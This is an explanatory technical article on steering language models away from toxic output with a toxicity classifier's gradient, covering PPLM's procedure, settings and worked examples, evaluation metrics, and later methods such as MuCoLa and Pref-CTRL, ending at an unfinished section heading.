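# Steering language models away from toxic text with the gradient of a toxicity classifier

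## Toxic text from language models, and the classifiers that detect it

A language model continues a text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Models trained on web pages learn the insults, slurs and threats on those pages, and sometimes reproduce them after harmless input. A toxicity classifier, usually a much smaller program, scores a text by how likely people are to find it abusive. Steering uses the classifier's output to influence the language model's choice of the next word. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a form of steering that uses the classifier's gradient. The gradient is a calculation of how to alter the language model's internal numbers so that the toxicity score falls, and the method applies it without changing the model's trained weights.

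Steering acts after training and before the text is complete, but developers can also intervene at other points. They can filter toxic documents out of the training data, although *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering seems to give durable protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity. They can train an existing model further, for example on pairs of preferred and dispreferred continuations of the same prompt, which *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses as a comparison. They can also block finished text that scores too high for toxicity, as Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* does with readers' comments above a default threshold of 0.8.

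Anyone deciding whether to steer a language model with the gradient of a toxicity classifier needs to know whether the method lowers toxicity, how much it reduces fluency, how much computing time it adds, what side effects it has, and what can be guaranteed about the output.

### From hidden states to the next word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The network's raw scores, or logits, are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the logits u into probabilities p that are positive and add up to 1:

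pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The four words get probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software draws one of them at random in those proportions, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Lowering the logit of "all" from 1.2 to 0.2 would reduce its probability from 0.44 to 0.23 and make the other three words more likely. Steering methods shift probability in this way, away from words that lead towards abuse.

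A transformer, the usual type of network for language models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector at each layer, drawing on the tokens before it. These vectors are called hidden states. A fixed matrix W converts the last hidden state, o, into the logits, so the next-token distribution is softmax(Wo). Each layer also stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value. Earlier tokens influence later ones only through this key-value history.

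The weights, including W, are the same for every text. The model computes the hidden states anew for each one, so changing them affects only the passage being generated.

### Why a harmless prompt can end in abuse

Training adjusts a language model's weights to give a higher probability to the word that came next in the training text. Abusive sentences count the same as any others. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over the web text used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The classifier scored 4.3% of the roughly 8 million documents as toxic, or about 340,000, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. In an open replica of the collection, 2.1% of documents scored as toxic.

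The same researchers gave five language models the first halves of sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. After prompts that scored as non-toxic, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time, and the five models ranged from 44% to 60%. The lowest figure came from a model given a control token for Wikipedia text, so an encyclopedic style did not help much. Some of the non-toxic prompts that most reliably led to toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or the first words of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

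A 48% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 tries is compatible with a rate as low as 2.6% for single continuations. The way the prompts were chosen also matters. Gehman and colleagues drew half of their source sentences from those that scored as toxic, but only about 22,000 of the 100,000 first halves scored as toxic. At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must therefore be openings of sentences that turned toxic in the original, and the models often continued such sentences much as the people who wrote them had.

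All five were also base models, which had only been pretrained on text. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages that developers now add, instruction tuning and preference alignment. Preference alignment aims partly to make the model less harmful.

### How people's labels become a score

Most of this literature takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people away from a discussion. Because this definition concerns a comment's effect on the conversation, it excludes false statements and dangerous instructions if they are polite.

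To build a classifier, researchers collect comments and pay people to judge them. The standard public example is the Jigsaw Toxic Comment data, a set of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The TensorFlow catalogue lists 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing. Each comment has a label of 0 or 1 for toxicity and for each of five subtypes: severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. A 1 means that the majority of annotators applied the label.

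Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, describe how they built a sister dataset about personal attacks. In a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments, under 1% were attacks, too few to learn from. They therefore added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and about 17% of these were attacks. At least ten people judged each comment, after passing a short test. Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. The toxicity data is similarly enriched. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) reports that 10% of it is toxic and calls the ratio artificial.

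Next, software converts each comment into numbers and fits a model that predicts the label from them. Wulczyn and colleagues counted short runs of letters and words. Dathathri and colleagues averaged the language model's own hidden states over the comment and trained a single layer on top, with about a thousand adjustable numbers. In the Wikipedia study, fitting meant reducing the cross-entropy between the label y and the prediction ŷ:

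H(y, ŷ) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

Suppose seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack. If the label records that split, a prediction of 0.5 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, and a prediction of 0.7 gives the minimum, 0.61. If the label records only the majority vote, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label. Their best network's scores followed the share of annotators who saw an attack more closely when it was trained on the splits (a rank correlation of 0.68, against 0.59 with majority votes), and it also predicted the majority vote slightly better.

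The choice of label also determines what a score means. A model trained on the share of raters who found each comment toxic predicts the fraction of people who would object, while one trained on majority votes, as the Jigsaw data encourages, predicts the probability that most people would. Perspective is trained on shares. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) reports that between 3 and 10 raters judged each training comment, and that a comment 6 of 10 found toxic was labelled 0.6. In documentation that a user quoted on GitHub, Perspective's developers say that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because 8 people in 10 would find it toxic. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version, trained on 38 million labelled records, that still returns a single number between 0 and 1 as its main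 output.

None of these numbers measures severity. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters miss, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 does not mean the text is half as harmful.

Detoxification research uses such classifiers to steer what a language model writes and to score the finished text. When one classifier does both, a good score may show only that the method has adapted to that classifier. In a similar case, *IF-GUIDE* used Detoxify both to remove training examples for its data-filtering comparison and to score the results, and described this as the best case for the defender. Gradient methods need access to the classifier's weights. Outside researchers can use Perspective to score text but not to obtain a gradient, because it runs on Google's servers and returns only scores.

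### What a gradient adds to a score

A developer can learn from a classifier's score that a text is probably toxic, but not what to change. In a University of Washington lecture, Tsvetkov (2022) defines the gradient of a function of many variables as a vector that points in the direction of the function's greatest increase. To reduce the function's value, one moves in the opposite direction.

In a made-up example, a classifier reads a hidden state of two numbers, a and b. It computes x = 2a − b and converts x to a toxicity score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At a = 1 and b = 1, x is 1 and the score is 0.73. The gradient of x is (2, −1), so raising a increases x twice as fast as raising b decreases it. A gradient step against toxicity might add 0.2 × (−2, 1), which gives a = 0.6 and b = 1.2. Now x is 0 and the score is 0.50. A step of the same length in the direction (1,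 2) would have left the score unchanged.

If a hidden state had only two numbers, we could find each slope by changing one number at a time and rerunning the classifier. A real hidden state has a thousand or more, so this would take at least a thousand runs for a single step. Backpropagation, the technique used to train neural networks, computes all the slopes in one backward pass.

Steering with a classifier's gradient works only if the classifier is differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in its input produces a tiny, calculable change in its output. A list of banned words isn't differentiable, because its output jumps when a banned word is added or removed and otherwise stays the same. Words are also discrete, so the text itself can't be changed by a tiny amount. The language model's hidden states are continuous, so software can change them by arbitrarily small amounts, and the softmax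 converts those changes into slightly different word probabilities.

A gradient is reliable only near the point where it was computed, and it reflects the classifier's errors. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked steps towards a classifier's target soon lead to unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier. An evaluation therefore has to measure fluency as well as toxicity.

### Measuring fluency and toxicity

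The usual stand-in for fluency is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a reference language model. Jurafsky and Martin define it, for a text of n tokens, as the inverse of the text's probability, adjusted for length:

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

If the reference model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token were instead an odd one with probability 0.001, the perplexity would rise to 20. Lower perplexity is better up to a point, but dull, repetitive text also has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Perplexities from models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare.

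For toxicity, Gehman and colleagues introduced two measures that most later studies report. Both start from k continuations of every prompt, with k = 25 as the standard. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the k continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k continuations scores 0.5 or more. An invented example with three prompts and four continuations each:

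| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.20 | no |
| B | 0.10, 0.62, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.62 | yes |
| C | 0.40, 0.70, 0.55, 0.92 | 0.92 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.20 + 0.62 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.58. Toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67, although only four of the twelve continuations reach 0.5 and the average score is 0.35. Both measures depend on the worst of several attempts, which suits a developer who worries about rare failures. Both also tend to rise with k, so a comparison is fair only when every method uses the same k.

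Steering can change toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity by different amounts. If it lowers the score of prompt B's worst continuation from 0.62 to 0.48 and changes nothing else, toxicity probability halves to 0.33, while expected maximum toxicity falls only from 0.58 to 0.53. If it instead lowers the score of prompt C's worst continuation from 0.92 to 0.70, expected maximum toxicity falls further, to 0.51, but toxicity probability does not change.

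## How PPLM turns a classifier's gradient into different words

PPLM treats steering as a problem of probability. A language model gives every text x a probability p(x). A classifier estimates p(a|x), the probability that the text has some attribute a, such as being non-toxic. The developer wants p(x|a), the distribution of texts the language model would write if it wrote only texts with that attribute. Bayes' rule connects the three:

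p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The divisor p(a) is the same for every text, so it only rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations. The language model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the classifier rates them 20%, 90% and 99% likely to be non-toxic. Multiplying each pair gives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.099, which rescale to about 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20 so that they sum to 1. The first continuation drops from most likely to second. The third stays last despite its 99% rating, because the language model gave it a probability of only 0.10.

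Nobody can list all the possible continuations of real text. A simple alternative is to let the language model write complete drafts and keep the first one that the classifier accepts. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), an article by the PPLM team, dismisses this as too slow because a model might write about countless other topics before it happened to write about politics. Slowness is less of a problem for toxicity, since most drafts are harmless. Dathathri and colleagues found that prompts engineered to provoke abuse led to toxic text 64% of the time on average. Even at that rate, the model would need fewer than three drafts on average to produce an acceptable one, if the classifier were reliable.

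The PPLM team took its alternative from image generation. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, applied the same formula to pictures. Taking logarithms turns the product p(x) · p(y|x) into a sum, so the gradients of the two parts can simply be added. Their method starts from an image and adjusts it again and again:

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise

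The ε₁ term makes the image look more like a real picture of any kind, and the ε₂ term makes the classifier more confident that the image shows the chosen class y, such as a piano. The noise adds variety. Nguyen and colleagues explain that without the ε₁ term, the search can end in "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but the classifier confidently assigns to the chosen class.

PPLM uses the same two gradients as the image method but applies them to the language model's internal state instead of to the text. It makes only a few adjustments before moving on to the next token, whereas the image method refines a whole picture. It adds no noise, since sampling each token already produces variety. These changes make the method practical for text, but its samples only approximately follow p(x|a).

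### The procedure for one token

For every new token, PPLM goes through the following steps:

1. The software runs the language model on the text so far and records the ordinary next-token distribution, p.
2. It runs the model again with an edited key-value history, H + ΔH, where the edit ΔH starts at zero. This gives a modified next-token distribution, p̃.
3. It feeds p̃ back into the model as a blend of possible next tokens and obtains a hidden state for that next position.
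4. It averages the hidden states of the whole text, including the new one. The one-layer classifier converts the average into a probability that the text is non-toxic.
5. Backpropagation computes how each number in ΔH affects the logarithm of that probability, and the software moves ΔH a small distance in the direction that raises it.
6. After m rounds of steps 2 to 5, the software runs the model with the final edited history and draws the next token from the resulting distribution.

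The update in step 5 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ controls how much the software evens out differences in that length. Detoxification uses γ = 1, which divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length α. Setting γ to 0 would use the raw gradient instead. The software calculates ‖g‖ separately for each layer of the transformer, so each layer's keys and values move the same distance.

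PPLM divides the gradient by its length, so it edits harmless text as much as abusive text. If the classifier rates a sentence 1% toxic, the gradient may be tiny, but the division scales it up and PPLM still takes a full step.

Dathathri and colleagues edit only the key-value history because earlier tokens influence later ones only through it. The edits, which they describe as "gradual reinterpretations of the past", leave the words already written unchanged. When the steering signal comes from a trained classifier, the edits cover the history of every token, including the prompt. When steering with a list of topic words, they found that editing the history of only the five most recent tokens gave more fluent passages.

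The equations leave some details open. In a copy of the research code on Hugging Face, the edited history carries over from one token to the next, so the edits accumulate. With ten updates per token, the code has changed the keys and values of the prompt's first word 200 times after 20 new tokens. Each new token also takes about 22 forward passes and 10 backward passes, compared with one forward pass in ordinary generation.

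In the same code, the classifier's gradient reaches the history only through p̃, the distribution of the next token. This is because the code treats the hidden states of the existing text as constants and computes the hidden state in step 3 with the unedited history. PPLM therefore has to make different words more likely, since it can't make the classifier miss an insult already in the text by distorting the insult's hidden states.

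### A blend instead of a sampled token

Step 3 doesn't draw a next token from p̃, append it to the text and score the result because, as with a list of banned words, there would be no gradient to follow. A tiny change in the probabilities nearly always leaves the drawn token the same and occasionally switches it to a different one.

PPLM therefore uses the expected embedding. An embedding is the vector that represents a token at a language model's input. PPLM multiplies each token's embedding by the token's probability and adds up the results. If p̃ gives "friend" 0.7 and "idiot" 0.3, the model receives 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. Moving one percentage point of probability between the words now shifts the input by a small, calculable amount. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) uses the same method to train language models to produce vectors that represent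 whole texts, also because sampling a discrete token would break the flow of gradients.

Two other methods can get a gradient through a random draw: REINFORCE, which draws samples and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. Dathathri and colleagues considered both but concluded that they would slow convergence, which matters because PPLM repeats the calculation several times for every token.

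Dathathri and colleagues call the blend a biased estimate in a later version of their paper. The score of a blend generally differs from the average score of the words in it. Suppose the made-up classifier that computes 2a − b reads embeddings directly, and that "idiot" has the embedding (2, 0), "friend" has (0, 2) and "man" has (1, 1). "Idiot" then scores 0.98 and "friend" 0.12, an average of 0.55. An equal blend of the two is (1, 1), which scores 0.73 and is identical to the embedding of "man". Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so a blend is unlikely to match a real word exactly. But blends still differ from real words, and the gradient can point towards a blend that scores well even though none of the words in it would.

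### Lowering toxicity and raising non-toxicity

Dathathri and colleagues describe detoxification as following the negative gradient of a toxicity classifier, which means lowering log p(toxic). The code on Hugging Face instead sets the target to the label "not toxic" and raises log p(non-toxic). For a classifier with only two classes, these point in the same direction. Write p for the probability of "toxic", so that the probability of "non-toxic" is 1 − p:

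- Lowering log p(toxic) follows −∇ log p = −∇p / p.
- Raising log p(non-toxic) follows ∇ log(1 − p) = −∇p / (1 − p).

The gradients for raising non-toxicity and lowering toxicity are both multiples of −∇p, and the first is p/(1 − p) times the second. It is 4.6 times as long at p = 0.82 and about a fiftieth as long at p = 0.02. If the software optimised only the classifier's score, dividing each gradient by its length with γ = 1 would remove this factor, and the two versions would produce identical edits.

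PPLM also optimises for fluency, though, and it adds the fluency term before it normalises, so the factor matters. For text that the classifier rates 2% toxic, the fluency term has about 49 times as much influence relative to the classifier in the code's version as it would if the code lowered log p(toxic). That seems sensible, since harmless text needs little correction. Anyone reimplementing PPLM from the paper's description could easily choose the other version and get somewhat different behaviour with the same settings.

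### Two brakes on the steering

Optimising only for a better score leads to text that merely fools the classifier, like the fooling images. According to the Uber article, optimising for positive sentiment alone can produce strings like "great great great great great". PPLM has two mechanisms for keeping the output close to what the original language model would write.

One is a penalty on the KL divergence between the modified and the original next-token distributions:

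KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σᵢ p̃ᵢ log(p̃ᵢ / pᵢ)

This penalty is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as steering moves probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original model. The software multiplies it by a weight, 0.01 in the team's experiments, and combines it with the classifier's objective before the backward pass. Each edit therefore balances improving the classifier's score against staying close to the original distribution. At the first new token, the penalty has no effect on the first update because the two distributions start identical.

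The other brake is geometric-mean fusion. It comes after the edits and does not change them. Instead of drawing the next token from p̃, the software draws it from

p̃^0.9 · p^0.1, rescaled to add up to 1

An exponent of 1 on p̃ gives the fully steered distribution, and an exponent of 0 gives the original. Dathathri and colleagues report that values from 0.8 to 0.95 work well. Fusion mainly lowers the probability of tokens that the original model would almost never write. Suppose steering gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the original model gave the first 0.5 and the second one in a million. After fusion with an exponent of 0.9, the second token is only 27% as likely as the first. The software then samples from the ten most probable tokens.

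Even so, steps that are too large ruin the text. The PPLM paper shows this with a list of science words and the prompt "The potato", changing only the step size. Up to 0.04, the samples read as ordinary prose and mentioned research more as the steps grew. At 0.05, the model wrote one sensible sentence and then repeated "experiment" over and over. At 0.1, the repetition began within the first sentence. The threshold varies, and another pair of samples broke down at 0.03. In those cases, editing the history for only the first 20 tokens produced much better text.

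Tuning the settings is harder than these examples suggest. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) tested 400 random combinations of settings on 31 pairs of prompts and word lists, generating five 20-token texts for each pair. Larger steps and a fusion weight closer to 1 were associated with lower perplexity but also more repetition, probably because repetitive text is easy to predict. A developer who tuned PPLM on perplexity alone could therefore choose settings that make the output worse.

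Both sets of tests used word lists, and repeating a listed word raises the score. A toxicity classifier has no such list, so the breakdown might look different or begin at another step size. The "great great great" example suggests that steering with a classifier can also cause repetition.

### The settings for detoxification

The settings that Dathathri and colleagues used to reduce toxicity are close to their settings for controlling sentiment with a classifier:

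| Setting | Detoxification | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per token (m) | 10 | 10 |
| Step size (α) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Normalisation exponent (γ) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| KL weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fusion weight | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Samples drawn for each output | 1 | 10 |
| Minimum score for varied wording | 0 | 0.9 |

The last two rows matter most for interpreting the results. For sentiment, the software generated ten versions of each passage, discarded the repetitive ones and kept the one the classifier scored best. For detoxification, it generated only one version. Any fall in toxicity in that experiment therefore comes from the edits rather than from choosing among drafts, which makes it a cleaner test of the gradient, but also no filter removed degenerate text.

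The sentiment experiment gives some idea of what the gradient does without selection. Human raters judged that 19.3% of unsteered samples had the intended sentiment, compared with 39.6% with steering alone and 73.7% with steering and selection. Steering alone lowered the samples' fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, and adding selection raised it to 3.29. The loss didn't show up in perplexity, which was 42.1 without steering and 41.8 with steering alone.

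These settings are for the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and a classifier that the team trained on the Jigsaw comment data. According to a copy of the project's instructions on GitHub, the main directory contains a different classifier and a different GPT-2 model from those in the paper, so anyone who runs that code will probably need to tune the settings again. Setting the step size to 0 restores the original model's behaviour, which provides a baseline for checking any other value.

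### A worked example

The following example simplifies one PPLM update to keep the arithmetic short. It edits a hidden state directly instead of the key-value history, and it leaves out the blend of next tokens and the KL penalty.

The hidden state is h = (1, 0.5), and the vocabulary has three words with the vectors (2, 0) for "idiot", (1, 1) for "man" and (0, 2) for "friend". The model computes each word's logit by multiplying h with the word's vector, number by number, and adding the products. The logits are 2, 1.5 and 1, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The classifier computes 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 from h, which corresponds to a toxicity score of 0.82.

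The gradient of the classifier's output is (2, −1), so steering moves h along (−2, 1). That vector has a length of √5, or about 2.24, so dividing by the length gives (−0.89, 0.45). A step of 0.5 in this direction changes h to about (0.55, 0.72). The classifier's output falls to 0.38 and the toxicity score to 0.59. The logits are now 1.11, 1.28 and 1.45. Recomputing the probabilities, and then fusing them with the originals at a weight of 0.9, gives:

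| Word | Original | After one step | After fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| "man" | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "friend" | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The insult "idiot" was the most likely word and is now the least likely, but the model would still write it three times in ten, because steering changes the probabilities of words without ruling any out. "Man" becomes slightly more probable even though its logit fell, because the logit of "idiot" fell much further.

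The example also shows that the KL penalty and fusion have little effect at the usual settings. The KL divergence between the first two columns of probabilities is 0.15. Multiplied by the weight of 0.01, this adds a penalty of 0.0015, while the classifier's part of the loss, −log p(non-toxic), falls by 0.80. Four more steps in the same direction would bring the toxicity score down to 0.02 and raise the probability of "friend" to 0.94, which fusion would reduce only to 0.92. The model would then write "friend" almost every time, much as the one steered towards science wrote "experiment". In this toy case, the size and number of the steps do far more to keep the text varied than either the KL penalty or fusion.

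### One token ahead, with a classifier for whole comments

PPLM optimises the attribute only for the next token, not for the finished text, an approach Yang and Klein (2021) call greedy in *FUDGE*. A word can be harmless in itself and still lead towards abuse. For example, some of the riskiest harmless-looking prompts in RealToxicityPrompts end with "full of". By the time the next word is an insult, there are few other ways to continue the sentence.

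This weakness may be smaller than it sounds. The language model uses the hidden state after "full of" to predict the next word, so that state should contain some trace of an upcoming obscenity. The classifier takes hidden states as input, but whether it detects that trace depends on its training. The research code can also look further ahead than its default of one token, but each additional token would mean feeding the model a blend computed from an earlier blend.

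Yang and Klein tested PPLM on a task that rewards planning, completing rhymed couplets from the first lines of Shakespeare's closing couplets. The model has to reach the right rhyme on the tenth syllable and end a sentence there. PPLM succeeded on none of the 154 couplets, the same as unsteered GPT-2. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and suspected that GPT-2's last hidden layer doesn't hold this information in an accessible form. The result is therefore better evidence of what a one-layer classifier can extract than of how PPLM's short horizon limits it. Toxicity is probably easier to extract than rhyme, since it depends much more on meaning.

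The classifier has a further handicap: it learned from complete comments and has to score unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a related kind of scoring model can give arbitrary scores to partial texts if it has learned only from comparisons between complete ones. The proof concerns reward models, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and PPLM's classifier has less freedom than that. Because it applies a single layer to an average, its raw output for a text is the average of one contribution from each token:

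w · (average of oᵢ) + b = average of (w · oᵢ + b)

Here oᵢ is the hidden state of token i, and w and b are the classifier's weights. A fragment's score therefore uses the same contributions as the finished comment's score, without those from later tokens. But training used only the average over each whole comment, so it did not optimize the classifier's accuracy on fragments.

Measurements on a larger classifier suggest that the problem is real and that training can fix much of it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) studied detectors that monitor a chatbot's answer as it appears. A detector trained on complete answers did well on them but clearly worse on partial ones. A detector trained for partial answers caught over 80% of harmful answers within the first 30% of their tokens. Rude comments may be harder to catch early than harmful chatbot answers, because an insult in the last word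 of a sentence gives less warning.

Averaging also discards word order, except for the order the language model has encoded in its hidden states. For this reason, *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) compared against PPLM only on controlling a text's content, and left it out of four tasks that depended on word position. Word order matters for toxicity because it determines who is insulting whom, and whether a sentence uses a slur or objects to one. A one-token insult also makes up a tenth of the average in a ten-token comment but a hundredth in a hundred-token one, so a word that greatly changes the score of a short reply may hardly change the score of a long one.

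## Applying the gradient to other parts of the model

PPLM edits the key-value history for one token at a time and looks only one token ahead. Later methods apply gradients to a whole draft, a hidden layer, the prompt, or the half-finished text inside a diffusion model. The choice of where to apply the gradient determines whether the classifier scores finished text or a fragment, how much computation steering takes, and whether the developer needs the classifier's weights. Researchers have tested several of these methods only on other properties, such as helpfulness or tone, so it is unclear how well they would work against toxicity.

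### A whole draft at once

Once PPLM has drawn a word, it never changes it. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, instead revise an entire draft many times, with a method called MuCoLa. The software sets the length in advance, fills every position with the embedding of a random word, and updates all the embeddings together for up to 250 rounds:

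e ← Proj(e − η · ∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) · z)

Here e holds the draft's embeddings, η is the step size, z is random noise, and E is the energy, a score that is low for fluent, non-toxic drafts. This mixture of gradient steps and noise is called Langevin dynamics, and it has the same form as the image method that inspired PPLM. The noise level β starts high, so the draft changes a lot at first, then shrinks so that the draft settles.

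Proj replaces every updated embedding with the nearest embedding of a real word. When Kumar and colleagues left this step out in early experiments, most low-energy drafts were garbled text. Projection also means that the classifier scores real words, whereas PPLM's classifier scores a blend. But projection undoes any update that moves an embedding less than halfway to its nearest neighbour.

The energy combines the language model's probability for the draft, P, with a limit ε on the toxicity score f:

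E = −log P + λ · (f − ε)

The weight λ changes as the draft does:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (f − ε))

Suppose the limit is 0.1 and α is 1. While the draft scores 0.6, λ grows by 0.5 each round, which gives the classifier's gradient more weight. Once the score falls to 0.05, λ shrinks by 0.05 each round until it reaches 0. At that point, unlike in PPLM, the classifier stops affecting the updates, and they depend only on the language model. If they push the score back above 0.1, λ starts to grow again.

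Kumar and colleagues argue that the finished text is therefore a true sample from the original language model. This can only be approximately true, because the theory of Langevin dynamics assumes continuous movement, and projection replaces that movement with jumps between words.

MuCoLa avoids two of PPLM's weaknesses. Its classifier scores complete drafts, and an insult near the end of a sentence can lead to a change near the beginning. However, the classifier has to use the language model's embedding table, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't use an existing classifier as it was and instead fine-tuned a RoBERTa model with GPT-2 Large's embeddings. Each round also needs a backward pass through both models. For a 20-token text, MuCoLa's 250 rounds are close to PPLM's 200 backward passes. In tests that included toxicity avoidance, MuCoLa matched or improved on competing methods.

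*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) applies Langevin dynamics to whole responses from a larger model, LLaMA-3 8B. It aims for general alignment with human preferences by sampling from a distribution proportional to P · exp(R/τ), where P is the language model's probability for the response, R is the score from a reward model (a network that rates responses), and τ controls how much the score matters. If R were the logarithm of the probability that a text is non-toxic, and τ were 1, this would be PPLM's target, p(x) · p(a|x). Unlike MuCoLa, the method has no threshold at which the reward stops mattering.

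### The last hidden layer

RE-Control (Kong et al., 2024) keeps PPLM's token-by-token generation but replaces the classifier with a value function, which uses the language model's current hidden state to estimate the reward the finished text will receive. If continuations of "full of" often end in abuse, the state after those two words should get a low value before any insult appears.

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) describes how to train the value function. The language model writes many responses, and a reward model scores each complete response. At the last token, the value function's target is that score. At every earlier token, the target is its own estimate for the next token. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimates and these targets, so information about the reward spreads back from the end of the text to the beginning. If half the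 responses from a given state earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, the best estimate for that state is 0.5.

During generation, the software adds a vector u to the last hidden state o, so the next-token distribution becomes softmax(W(o + u)). It finds u by repeated gradient steps on the value function V:

u ← u + α · ∇V(o + u)

Ashrafi and colleagues take 100 of these steps per token, ten times as many as PPLM. Each step takes little compute because the gradient passes through V, a small three-layer network, and not through the language model. Their formulation also adds a second vector to the hidden representation that the model carries forward to the next token.

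Most of the work in RE-Control is training its value function, which happens before it steers any text. According to Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, the RE-Control study collected hidden states and rewards from 349,000 prompts for this training. Kanai and colleagues obtained higher rewards without a value function or a gradient. They add random noise to the last hidden states, generate several responses, and shift the average of the noise towards the noise that produced the responses with the highest rewards.

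Pref-CTRL changes only how the value function learns. Preference datasets contain pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and Ashrafi and colleagues add two terms to the training loss:

- A margin term, −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It falls as the value function rates the preferred response further above the rejected one.
- A regulariser, (V(generated) − V(preferred))², which discourages the value function from rating the model's own text very differently from text that people liked.

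Three language models then judged how often the steered responses were better than the answers people had preferred. Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all twelve combinations of judge, base model and dataset. For Vicuna-7B on questions from Reddit, Pref-CTRL raised the rate from 66.8% to 73.5% with one judge and from 66.7% to 70.0% with another. The other ten gains, on 1,000 test prompts, were at most 1.6 percentage points. In one setting, Ashrafi and colleagues also compared Pref-CTRL with sampling several drafts and keeping the one with the highest reward, which needs no gradient. That method came within 1.5 points of Pref-CTRL with two of the three judges. None of these tests measured toxicity.

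A newer method edits the same layer but measures the reward on complete responses. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use REINFORCE, which the PPLM team had rejected as too slow. They sample K responses, score each one, and estimate the gradient for the vector u at each position as

g = average of (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ) · Wᵀ(eᵢ − pᵢ)

Rᵢ is the reward of response i, and R̄ᵢ is the average reward of the other responses. The vector eᵢ has a 1 for the token the model wrote at a given position and 0 elsewhere, and pᵢ holds the probabilities of all tokens at that position. If a response scores above the average of the others, the update makes its tokens more likely. The reward can come from any scorer, including one that runs on someone else's server.

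Entesari and colleagues also penalise each edit by its effect on word probabilities instead of by its length. The penalty is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities, and it approximates the KL divergence for small edits. In the earlier example with "idiot", "man" and "friend", one gradient step had a KL divergence of 0.15, and this formula gives 0.13. An edit that added the same amount to all three logits would have a penalty of zero, because softmax would give the same probabilities as before.

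On human-preference and coding tasks, with models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, this method found the highest-reward responses in six of seven settings. Part of that success comes from choosing among drafts, since the software keeps the best response it produces along the way.

### A middle layer

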